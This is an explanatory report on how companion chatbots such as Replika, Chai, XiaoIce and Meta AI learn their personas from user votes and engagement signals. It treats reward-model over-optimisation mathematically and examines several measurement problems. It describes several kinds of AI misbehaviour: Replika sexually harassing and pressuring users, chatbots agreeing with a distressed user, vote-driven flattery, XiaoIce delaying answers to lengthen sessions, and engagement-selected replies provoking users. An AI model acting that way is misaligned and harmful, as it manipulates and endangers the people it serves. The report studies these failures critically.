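# Safety failures in chatbots that learn their persona from user feedback and ratings

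## How a companion chatbot learns from its users

A companion app offers a chatbot mainly as a friend, partner, mentor or character. Developers collect users' reactions, and some use them to decide how the chatbot will talk. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or an emoji. Implicit feedback is behaviour the developer interprets as a judgement, such as continuing the conversation, asking for a different reply, or leaving. A chatbot's learned persona is the part of its manner and character that comes at least partly from its users, not just from its designers' instructions. This persona can become flattering, manipulative, sexually aggressive or abusive even if no designer wanted it to.

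The American company Luka launched the companion app Replika in 2017. Vice's *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me* (2023) includes an account from L.C. Kent, who downloaded it in 2021. Kent said his Replika insisted that it could see he was naked and that it was mad he had a boyfriend. He told it that he was uncomfortable, not knowing that he could type a direct command to make it stop. "I thought I was teaching it by communicating with it," he said. The Replika seemed to him to press harder, and he deleted the app.

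Kent's idea of teaching the chatbot was reasonable, and the company encouraged it. Whether the chatbot could learn from his objection depends on where in the system the objection went.

### Three places where a chatbot can adapt

The next reply is the easiest thing for a user to change. A language model computes a likely continuation from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context, which consists of the recent messages and any notes the app inserts. The weights normally stay fixed while people chat, but the context changes with each message. Kent's objection entered the context as soon as he sent it. As part of the context, it affected only his conversation, and it would not necessarily have changed the replies in the way he wanted. Training text includes plenty of dialogue in which one character protests and the other carries on, and a protest about a sexual remark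 keeps the sexual subject in the context. Replika advises users who dislike a reply to change the subject, which makes sense for changing the next reply.

The chatbot's context is also limited in length. Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko described the company's own reply generator in *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), slides from about 2021. He reported that his team had capped the model's input and output at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. If Kent was talking to that model, his complaint could have dropped out of the context within a few exchanges unless the app had stored it. Apps usually get around such a limit with stored memory, saving a fact and putting it back into the context later. Replika users can view, add, update and delete these memories one by one, according to the company's help page *Can I delete my conversations*.

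A second possibility is that the app keeps a profile, or even a separate model, for each user. Replika describes its memory as layered, with some items visible in a Memory tab and others in "a deeper system" that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. The company also says the chatbot develops as it gains levels. It may try out topics between levels 10 and 30, reflects the user's preferences more clearly by about level 30, and is usually settled by level 50. All of this could run on a list of preferences, a score for each topic, or a small set of extra weights that the app loads for each account. Replika does not specify which in its help pages. According to Replika, a user who wants to get rid of all of this must permanently delete the account and create another.

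All users share the same model weights and reply-ranking rules. These change when the developer trains and releases a new version, which affects even users who never rated a reply, and no single user can reverse the change. Replika tells users whose companion feels different after an update to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again, so personalization has to compensate for a change in the shared system.

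| Where the change happens | How fast | Who is affected | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and stored memory | At the next reply | One user | Change the subject, start afresh, delete the memory |
| Profile or model for one user | Over many conversations | One user | New feedback, or a full reset if the app has one |
| Shared weights or ranking | At each release | Everyone | Only the developer can, by restoring or retraining a version |

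"S", another of Vice's interviewees, had more success than Kent. She is a rape survivor whose Replika turned violent in conversation, and she reported that she was able to train it to be kinder. Her account is decent evidence that Replika adapts to individual users to some extent, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot had updated a stored profile of her or was responding to the gentler text she had added to the conversation's context.

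Kent's words could affect the shared model only if Luka's engineers had set it up to learn from them. A typed objection can count as implicit feedback even though it is not a vote, and how it is interpreted depends on the signal chosen. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained social chatbots on signals that included the length and sentiment of the user's later messages. A long, angry paragraph from Kent would have scored well on length and badly on sentiment.

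### From votes to a changed model

User votes could retrain little of Replika in its first years. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in early 2023, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, that the product had once been 90% scripts, retrieval models and datasets, and 10% generative AI. Scripts are replies, or sequences of replies, that staff write in advance. A retrieval model picks the best match from a stock of finished replies, which in Kuyda's example numbered 100,000. The generative part composed new sentences, and the team published some of it as CakeChat, a neural dialogue system that its AI lead described in RE•WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?*. Kuyda recalled that the generative models of that period were so poor that a randomiser might have done as well. By 2023, generative models made up 90% of the product, which she said made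 it much harder to control.

The flip also changes what user votes can affect. Votes on scripted lines can at most change how often a line appears, and staff can read every line, but votes that train a generator change which sentences it will compose, including ones nobody has read yet.

Fedorenko's slides give the clearest account of that training. In 2020 Replika joined the test programme for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and then built a replacement to avoid the cost and the terms of use. The team started from GPT-2, an earlier, smaller OpenAI model with public weights, and fine-tuned it on conversations from Twitter. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a narrower set of examples, so that it produces text more like them. The team's logs held GPT-3's past replies with users' upvotes and downvotes, and the team next trained the model on the upvoted replies. The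 stated target was the share of upvotes.

Fedorenko concluded that the finished model beat the OpenAI service in quality. But the online measure of quality was the share of upvotes, which the team had trained the model to increase. The result therefore shows that users upvoted more, but not whether the replies did them any good. The training set also excluded downvoted replies, just as it excluded unrated ones, so with this kind of fine-tuning, a thumbs-down from Kent would have had the same effect as no rating.

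The same system handled about 200 requests a second and generated ten candidate replies for each. Fedorenko did not specify how it chose among the ten. A common way is to train a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a reply. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, an early large-scale example, trained rankers on 133 million pairs of human feedback data from Reddit, using upvotes and reply counts, and then used them to rank machine-written responses. Generating N replies and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating is called best-of-N selection.

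Best-of-N can change the persona a great deal without changing the generator's weights. Suppose a model writes a flirtatious reply 5% of the time, and the reward model always scores flirtation highest. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is flirtatious is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the reward model will always select a flirtatious reply if there is one. The user therefore sees flirtation about eight times as often. Chai Research, the maker of another companion app, found a log-linear relationship between performance and the number of candidates, meaning that each doubling of N gave about the same gain. It could not feasibly test 32 or more candidates because the replies took too long.

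Reinforcement learning moves the preference into the weights. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more probable; over many rounds the generator comes to produce unprompted what best-of-N would have had to pick out. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left alone the process would chase the score anywhere, so developers usually hold the new model close to a reference model, the earlier version from which training penalises departure. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

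$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the predicted rating of reply $y$ in context $x$, KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The best solution multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the reference model flatters half the time and is candid half the time, and the reward model rates flattery one point higher. The trained model then flatters 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, but the developer's choice of $\beta$ determines how much they shape the persona.

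The last method is the A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. Replika described one in a post on safety. Its staff wrote several hundred example answers on subjects such as racism and abuse, fine-tuned the chatbot on them, and then checked, among other things, whether users marked fewer replies as offensive. An A/B test doesn't adjust the model's weights, but a company that keeps shipping the winner is selecting versions by user behaviour, even if it never trains on user votes.

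### What Luka has disclosed, and what it has not

Users can press a message and choose upvote, downvote, love, funny, offensive or meaningless. Replika tells them that this helps "your Replika" learn, though it might take a little while to notice. Luka, the company that makes Replika, has given developers and journalists a different account. In its safety post, it wrote that votes and labels are used to fine-tune "our language model", which is shared, and that it had successfully implemented a version of RLHF using user feedback. Both accounts can be true if votes feed both a personal profile and the shared model's weights. Luka has not explained how much goes to each, so a user who upvotes an affectionate reply cannot tell whether she is changing her own companion or making a very slight change to several million.

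An interviewer asked Kuyda whether erotic use fed back through the data and changed the chatbot's behaviour for other users. She answered with a point about product design, that one app cannot serve too many different purposes, and did not address the feedback mechanism.

Replika's written policies only partly explain how it learns from users. In February 2023 the Italian website civile.it (2023) reposted a version of the privacy policy that listed training Replika's machine learning models among the uses of text messages. Mozilla's reviewers complained in *Replika*, a privacy review, that the policy they read did not specify how much chat information went into training. Replika's newer *Privacy Policy* commits the company to anonymising feedback and "small portions" of messages before using them to train its own safety algorithms and improve the chatbot's performance. Replika now also sends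 conversations to outside AI providers, whose models generate replies and who are not allowed to train on the data. Fedorenko's description may therefore be out of date. If an outside model writes the replies, votes might influence them mainly through whatever Replika still runs itself, perhaps a ranker or a filter. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has opened an investigation into how the company trained the model behind the service, after fining Luka €5 million.

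### Drift, and how to recognise it

Kuyda gave one example of feedback changing everybody's Replika. When her interviewer found the replies oddly short, she blamed "training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much". She explained that users tend to like shorter, sweeter messages, so the model had come to write them. Nobody at Luka had decided to make Replika terse, so this is an example of drift, a gradual change in a chatbot's behaviour over conversations or training rounds that nobody chose. Her explanation is plausible, and as head of the company she had little reason to invent it, but she offered no comparison that would isolate the cause. Fedorenko's team had fine-tuned on Twitter and capped the output at 100 tokens, either of which could also shorten replies.

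In this report, a safety failure is a reply or pattern of replies that foreseeably harms someone, or that deceives, pressures, degrades or sexually pursues a user who has not willingly agreed to it. Short replies are a form of drift, but they are not a safety failure. The definition does not depend on the user's rating, because people can upvote a reply that harms them and downvote one that is merely dull.

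Safety failures can also have causes other than drift. In an example from Replika's safety post, a user types "I'm not good enough", and the chatbot agrees. For a person in distress that is a failure, and it could have at least four causes. The base model may have done this before any user voted, because agreeing is a common way to continue a conversation; Replika blamed a model that takes the words at face value. The designers may have written a persona instruction such as "always validate what the user says". The user may have set up a role-play an hour earlier and asked for a merciless drill sergeant, in which case the reply may be what he wanted and not a failure. Or the votes may have trained the model to agree, since Replika conceded in the same post that the model may start agreeing too much when users upvote replies that agree with them.

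The transcript looks nearly the same in the first, second and fourth of these cases, so the developer has to change one factor at a time. In an invented example, the developer runs 1,000 test conversations that contain the sentence and no role-play. With the current persona instruction, the model agrees in 40 of them before any feedback training, 90 after one round of training on votes, and 160 after a second. Removing the persona instruction from the latest version lowers the figure only to 150. The base model and the instruction therefore explain a minority of the harmful replies, and most of the rise came with the feedback rounds. Each round also added new chat logs, so the developer should retrain on the same logs with the votes shuffled at random. If agreement climbs to 160 again, the logs caused the rise, not the votes. To check for drift inside a single account, the developer can send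 the same sentence from a new account on the same version. A large gap between the old and new accounts points to memory or the profile.

Kent could not have run any of these checks. Vice attributed experiences like his to chatbots learning from how all users treat them, so that many users seeking sex would produce a sexual chatbot. That may be right, but it is a claim about the shared weights, and a conversation on one man's phone looks the same whether the behaviour came from other people's upvotes or from the original Twitter data. Luka has the older versions and vote logs that could distinguish the two causes.

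## What ratings and engagement signals measure

Luka's vote logs could show which replies Replika users upvoted, but not why, and they contain nothing from users who never voted. Every feedback signal has a version of this problem, because the developer sees what users did and has to guess what they thought.

### Eight signals and how to misread them

A high star rating doesn't necessarily mean that a user liked a reply. The Chai app asks users to rate about 5% of its chatbots' replies from one to four stars. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 84.3% of ratings were four stars and only 1.6% were one star. With so little variation, it is hard to tell whether users gave four stars because they liked the reply or just to dismiss the prompt. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations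 by 1.2%, with an error of 2.5 points either way, so it may have had no effect. Reward models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, so knowing which replies users disliked was more useful than knowing which ones got the top rating.

A thumbs up shows that the user approved of a reply, and the developer infers that the reply was good. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied typed praise, such as "Great job!", in public logs of conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. The researchers read through examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Training on that praise would reward the model for breaking its rules.

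A user can press retry to get a different reply to the same message. The developer takes this as a sign that the first reply failed, though a user enjoying a scene may retry just to see how else it could go. A user who is really upset by a reply may not retry at all. If the developer counts every reply without a retry as good, that will include a sexual remark that made a user close the app in disgust.

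The Chai app also lets users edit what the chatbot wrote. Chai Research interprets an edit as a sign of serious frustration, typically after several retries. That's plausible, but a user writing a story with the chatbot might change a character's name and be happy with the rest.

The simplest implicit signal is whether the user sends another message. Developers infer interest when the user continues and a lack of interest when the user stops. But Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%, so some people stop because the app is slow. Others stopped because users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, which produced a visible spike in conversations of exactly that length. If developers treat the last reply as the reason a conversation ended, they will fault whatever the chatbot wrote just before the limit.

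Session length measures how long users keep chatting. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described an early example in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. He had built news and recipe bots that nobody wanted. Then his sister submitted a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 active users spending an average of 20 minutes each. He concluded that this was what people wanted from the app. He was probably right about the demand, but the session times don't show whether users felt better afterwards.

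Chai's main goal is to increase the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. The inference is that people return to a chatbot they like and leave one they don't. But Beauchamp said that when the app outgrew its servers, new users arrived during outages, found it broken and left, regardless of the quality of the replies.

Payment doesn't distinguish a satisfied user from one who can't stop, though it seems harder to fake because it costs the user money. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page claims that monetisation and engagement rise only when the AI gets better. But when the free limit was 70 messages, users could pay for more. A lonely user who reached the limit during a bad night and paid to keep talking might have been satisfied or unable to stop, and the company would have recorded the same sale either way.

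### XiaoIce and the long conversation

Social chatbots were designed for engagement well before large language models. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China in 2014. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), Shum, He and Li defined its measure of success as conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between user and chatbot in a session. They expected a CPS of 1 from web search, which should succeed on the first try, 1 to 3 from a personal assistant, and 10 or more from a social chatbot, which should keep the user talking.

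In one example from XiaoIce's designers, a user asks the chatbot the time. XiaoIce knows the answer but first says something else to draw the user out, then gives the time and asks whether the user is planning a trip. The designers present this as emotional intelligence, and in a chat between friends it might be. It also raises conversation turns per session (CPS) by delaying the answer the user asked for.

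Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported that average conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 for the first version to 23 by 2016, then stayed there until 2018. Conversations between humans averaged 9 in their user study. The longest recorded session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Shum and colleagues had cited such sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value to users. Zhou and colleagues mentioned that Microsoft had set a 30-minute timeout to make users take breaks for their health. The team therefore knew that more turns could be bad for a user, but under CPS every extra turn counted as success.

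Zhou and colleagues anticipated some gaming of conversation-turns per session (CPS). A chatbot can raise CPS in the current conversation by repeating "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but people soon tire of that. Useful skills shorten the current session but bring the user back. The team therefore averaged CPS over one to six months and millions of active users. However, people who leave drop out of the average. Suppose an app has 90 casual users whose sessions last 5 turns and 10 heavy users whose sessions last 50, and everyone has the same number of sessions. CPS is 9.5. If a change to the persona drives away half of the casual users, CPS rises to 13.2 even though nobody's conversations have improved.

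Microsoft also tracked the number of active users, which would reveal this. Other systems measure short-term engagement by turns per session and long-term engagement by sessions per user, according to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022). But neither number can reveal whether a chatbot keeps people talking and coming back by making them feel guilty about leaving.

### Chai's reward model

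Irvine and colleagues used engagement to train a chatbot system, not just to measure it. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then labelled replies automatically from what users did. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least two more messages and didn't ask for a retry. They trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it. In the app, the GPT-2 model was used for best-of-N selection, choosing the reply with the highest predicted score, usually from four GPT-J candidates.

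The team first tested each reward model for about twelve hours to see whether conversations got longer. If a model beat the previous best, they ran a slower test on groups of at least 10,000 new users and counted who was still around over the next thirty days. The authors summarise the results as a gain of up to 70% in conversation length, which "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention. Those two numbers come from different tests. In the thirty-day comparison of three labels, the results relative to having no reward model were:

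| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users. Conversation length was therefore a rather poor stand-in even for Chai's own commercial goal, and using it to choose which models to test for retention could have screened out good ones. The error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the bottom two rows may not differ. The gains are also relative, and the paper doesn't give the actual rates. If 10% of users had stayed without the reward model, a 30% gain would mean that 13% stayed with it.

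Adding behaviour data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5. This gives companies a good reason to record everything their users do.

Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention, but not harm. They didn't count abusive or sexual replies, ask users how they felt, or compare what the chatbot said with and without the reward model. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the reward model made Chai's chatbots more dangerous or safer. They released the conversations and labels behind the work, so other researchers could investigate this. The paper is unfinished, with "X%" in places where a result should be.

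Chai's headline measure, average conversation length, leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages, which come from the users one would most want to check on. The exclusion is statistically sound, because a few enormous conversations would otherwise dominate the average and keep it from stabilizing. But on one day in October 2022, it would have left out about 6,400 conversations of more than 500 messages, including about 530 of more than 5,000. These were 1.2% and 0.1% of the 531,044 conversations Chai recorded that day.

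Chai has since moved to faster feedback. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company shows users two replies from competing models, asks which is better, and gets a reliable ranking from about 5,000 replies. A cycle that used to take thirty days now takes about three hours. He acknowledged a weakness of these votes, saying he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear, and wondered whether that was a real improvement or a superficial one. He also said the company stopped needing a safety evaluation within a month because it had dealt with the issue, but he didn't say what the evaluation tested.

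### The few who rate

Chai Research has published daily counts that show how rarely users give explicit feedback. Of the 70 million replies the company reports per day, users retried 14 million (20%), edited 2.1 million (3%) and gave star ratings to 700,000 (1%).

Combining these counts with the figures from Irvine and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often users leave replies unrated. If the app asked for ratings on 5% of replies, it asked 3.5 million times a day and users ignored four requests out of five. If 1.6% of ratings were one star, users gave 11,200 one-star ratings a day, or one for every 1,250 retries, so they were evidently dissatisfied far more often than their ratings showed.

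None of this would matter much if the people who rate wanted the same things as everyone else. Suppose they don't. In an invented version of the app, 5% of users love flirtation and the other 95% would rather not have it. Everyone receives the same number of replies, but the enthusiasts rate 12% of theirs and the rest rate only 0.42%:

- The enthusiasts receive 3.5 million replies and submit 420,000 ratings.
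- Everyone else receives 66.5 million replies and submits about 280,000 ratings.

Consider a chatbot where 5% of users prefer flirtatious replies and supply 60% of the ratings, while the rest prefer ordinary replies. If each group gives four stars to what it likes and one star to what it doesn't, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings will predict a 60% chance of four stars for a flirtatious reply and a 40% chance for an ordinary one. Best-of-N selection picks the candidate with the highest predicted rating, so every user will get a flirtatious reply whenever one is among the candidates.

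The reward model takes the conversation as input along with the reply, so it could learn that users respond well to flirtation only when they are already flirting. That would protect a user who has spent an hour discussing her job, but it would do little for someone who has just typed "hello", because the conversation so far gives little evidence of what they want.

Beauchamp's answer to this kind of worry is that people's tastes are similar. He argued that people mostly find the same things funny, so a single ranking works very well for the whole population. If he's right, it matters less who does the rating. But in the same interview he recalled being surprised by the demand for characters who bully the user, a taste that plenty of people presumably don't share. Chai hasn't published anything on how its raters differ from the users who ignore the prompt.

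Implicit signals avoid part of the problem because every user produces them, but some users produce many more than others. Chai's training data has one row for each chatbot reply, so a conversation of 500 messages supplies about 250 rows and one of ten messages supplies five. Unless the developer corrects for this, the reward model learns mostly from the heaviest users.

### What the chatbot does to earn each signal

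Chai's tests couldn't show how the replies themselves changed. Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University examined this in a study they presented at a conference in 2024. The study is now dated, since it used a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and conversations from 2022 and early 2023, but it remains an unusually direct comparison of signals.

The team labelled 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages by what the user did next. They trained a separate classifier for each signal and used it to select the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers then compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's normal ones. A language model checked the replies for bad behaviour, and its judgements matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, net preference is the share of comparisons the selected reply won minus the share it lost.

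| Signal the classifier predicts | Net preference | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| User writes at least 5 words, with joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for chatbot messages that got any reply from the user made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. Pang and colleagues suspected that it was provoking users into answering one more time. This signal is close to the "continue" label that Chai used. Selecting for long user replies produced the chatbot messages that crowdworkers liked most, but also somewhat more unfriendly ones, possibly because provocation also draws long replies. Selecting for joy in the user's reply improved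 the chatbot's messages and halved the number of controversial ones.

These percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per signal. At that size, the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% is only seven replies and could easily be chance. The rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is borderline, and the fall to 8.5% is fairly solid. So the evidence that a joy signal makes a chatbot less controversial is stronger than the evidence that a length signal makes it more controversial or unfriendly.

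Joy isn't a safe target either. Pang and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. They judged only single replies and never tested the new versions with real users, so they couldn't see how a companion that always aims for joy would change over a month.

### How noisy is the feedback?

More recent studies disagree about how much developers can learn from users' reactions, and Liu and colleagues are pessimistic. They annotated 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly complaints. When they used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically, it missed nearly two thirds of the real cases and was right about only 61% of the messages it flagged. The team then had a stronger model rewrite the replies that users had complained about, using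 the complaints as a guide, and trained on the results. The training improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that evaluation by language models can miss improvements made using user feedback. In its experiments, two models revised replies that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

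An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They used a reward model to compare replies written using a complaint with replies written from scratch. The replies that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, and 48% when it was. A developer who evaluates feedback training with an automatic judge may therefore discard real improvements. However, the fix rates are less certain than they look, because they also come from a language model, and its judgments of the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

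Both teams studied written complaints to general-purpose chatbots, which at least describe what went wrong, unlike a retry or a one-star rating. Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter classified just 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should affect the answer given to all future users. As an example of a complaint that shouldn't, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The share of feedback that should stay with one account is probably higher in a companion app, where one user wants a gentle listener and another asks for a bully.

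## When a higher predicted score stops meaning a better reply

A reward model learns from chatbot replies that people have already rated. When developers train a chatbot to raise the predicted score, it starts writing replies unlike any of those, and the reward model's scores for them are guesses. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the predicted score after what it was meant to measure has stalled or started to fall.

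Over-optimisation is a different mistake from choosing a bad signal. Kuyda said that Replika's users had taught it to write short, sweet replies. In a hypothetical version, users have rated only replies of 10 to 60 words and preferred the shorter ones. A reward model could learn that shorter is always better, and training against it would produce three-word replies that users dislike. This is over-optimisation, and the developer can correct it by collecting ratings of three-word replies. But if users upvote the three-word replies too, while getting less out of their conversations, the reward model predicts votes accurately and votes are the wrong thing to predict. Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because it would only make the model better at predicting votes.

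### Measuring over-optimisation

Checking whether replies with higher predicted scores are actually better would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to compare pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to score well on one of the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

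For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, $a$ sets how fast the gain rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast that rise slows and reverses. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train directly on preferred and rejected replies.

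Some of the shortfall is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality of a reply plus a random error, then picking high-scoring replies favors those whose errors raised their scores. When the errors vary as much as the quality does, a predicted gain of two points yields a true gain of one point on average. This noise slows progress, but the true score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to replies outside the range of the reward model's training data, like the three-word replies above.

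More ratings help, though less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain that a developer can get from $M$ comparisons:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among replies, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer who raises $K$ well above the logarithm can expect no further gain and risks over-optimising. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. The team tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater. The best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ itself fitted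 almost as well for the smallest reward model.

These experiments treat the rater's scores as the truth, so none of them can include a rater who chooses badly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They note that real labellers sometimes pick a reply that only appears to do what they wanted.

### How a small preference compounds

With a KL penalty, the best solution reweights every reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, as in the earlier flattery example. The rescaling cancels when we compare two kinds of reply, A and B:

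$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of reply A against reply B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the replies' rewards and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The reason A scores higher doesn't affect this factor. In the Gao experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it limits how much training changes the model without making those changes better.

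Now suppose that 1% of a companion's replies cross a boundary, for instance by making a sexual remark to someone who hasn't invited it. That is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that the reward model scores these replies higher than the others by exactly $\beta$, so that each round multiplies their odds by $e$, or about 2.72. The result after several rounds depends on which model the developer uses as the reference:

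| After round | Reference is the newest model | Reference is the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2.7% |

If the original model is the reference in every round, each round has the same solution and the share stays at 2.7%. When the newest model is the reference instead, the multipliers compound, so four rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a quarter as strong, even though the developer never changed the penalty. Monitoring the KL divergence within each round wouldn't give much warning, because it never exceeds 0.10, while the final model's divergence from the original is 0.99.

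The example assumes there are only two kinds of reply, the reward gap stays constant, and every round of training reaches its best solution. Real training usually stops before reaching the best solution. The gap would also change as users saw more of these replies. Some would object, as Kent did, and the next reward model might score the replies lower. But if the people who object delete the app, as he did, their ratings disappear and the gap could widen.

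In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds, again with a larger model as the rater. Each round, they collected new preferences on the latest model's replies and trained a new reward model. When they restarted from the original model each time, the true score improved every round, though the gains shrank after the third. When they continued from the latest model instead, it moved further from the original with each round. It over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover in the third or fourth.

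That supports using a fixed starting point, but it doesn't mean fresh ratings would stop the drift in the example. Wolf and colleagues' new ratings could correct a reward model that had misjudged the rater. If the people who rate a companion app really do rate boundary-crossing replies higher, new ratings will reproduce the gap. A fixed starting point also holds back changes that the developer wants.

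### Why love reactions taught a chatbot to say goodbye

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can press and hold one of its messages to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one.

The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of love reactions was ten points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The link may not be causal, since cheerful people may be more likely both to leave love reactions and to come back. The researchers then trained a reward model on a million messages to predict love reactions and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained to earn them.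 Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real reactions. The model also tended to give valid refusals lower scores, because users seldom leave a love reaction when the chatbot refuses. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both predicted by reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then received at least a million user prompts in an A/B test.

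| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid. It means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent when one user may have sent many.

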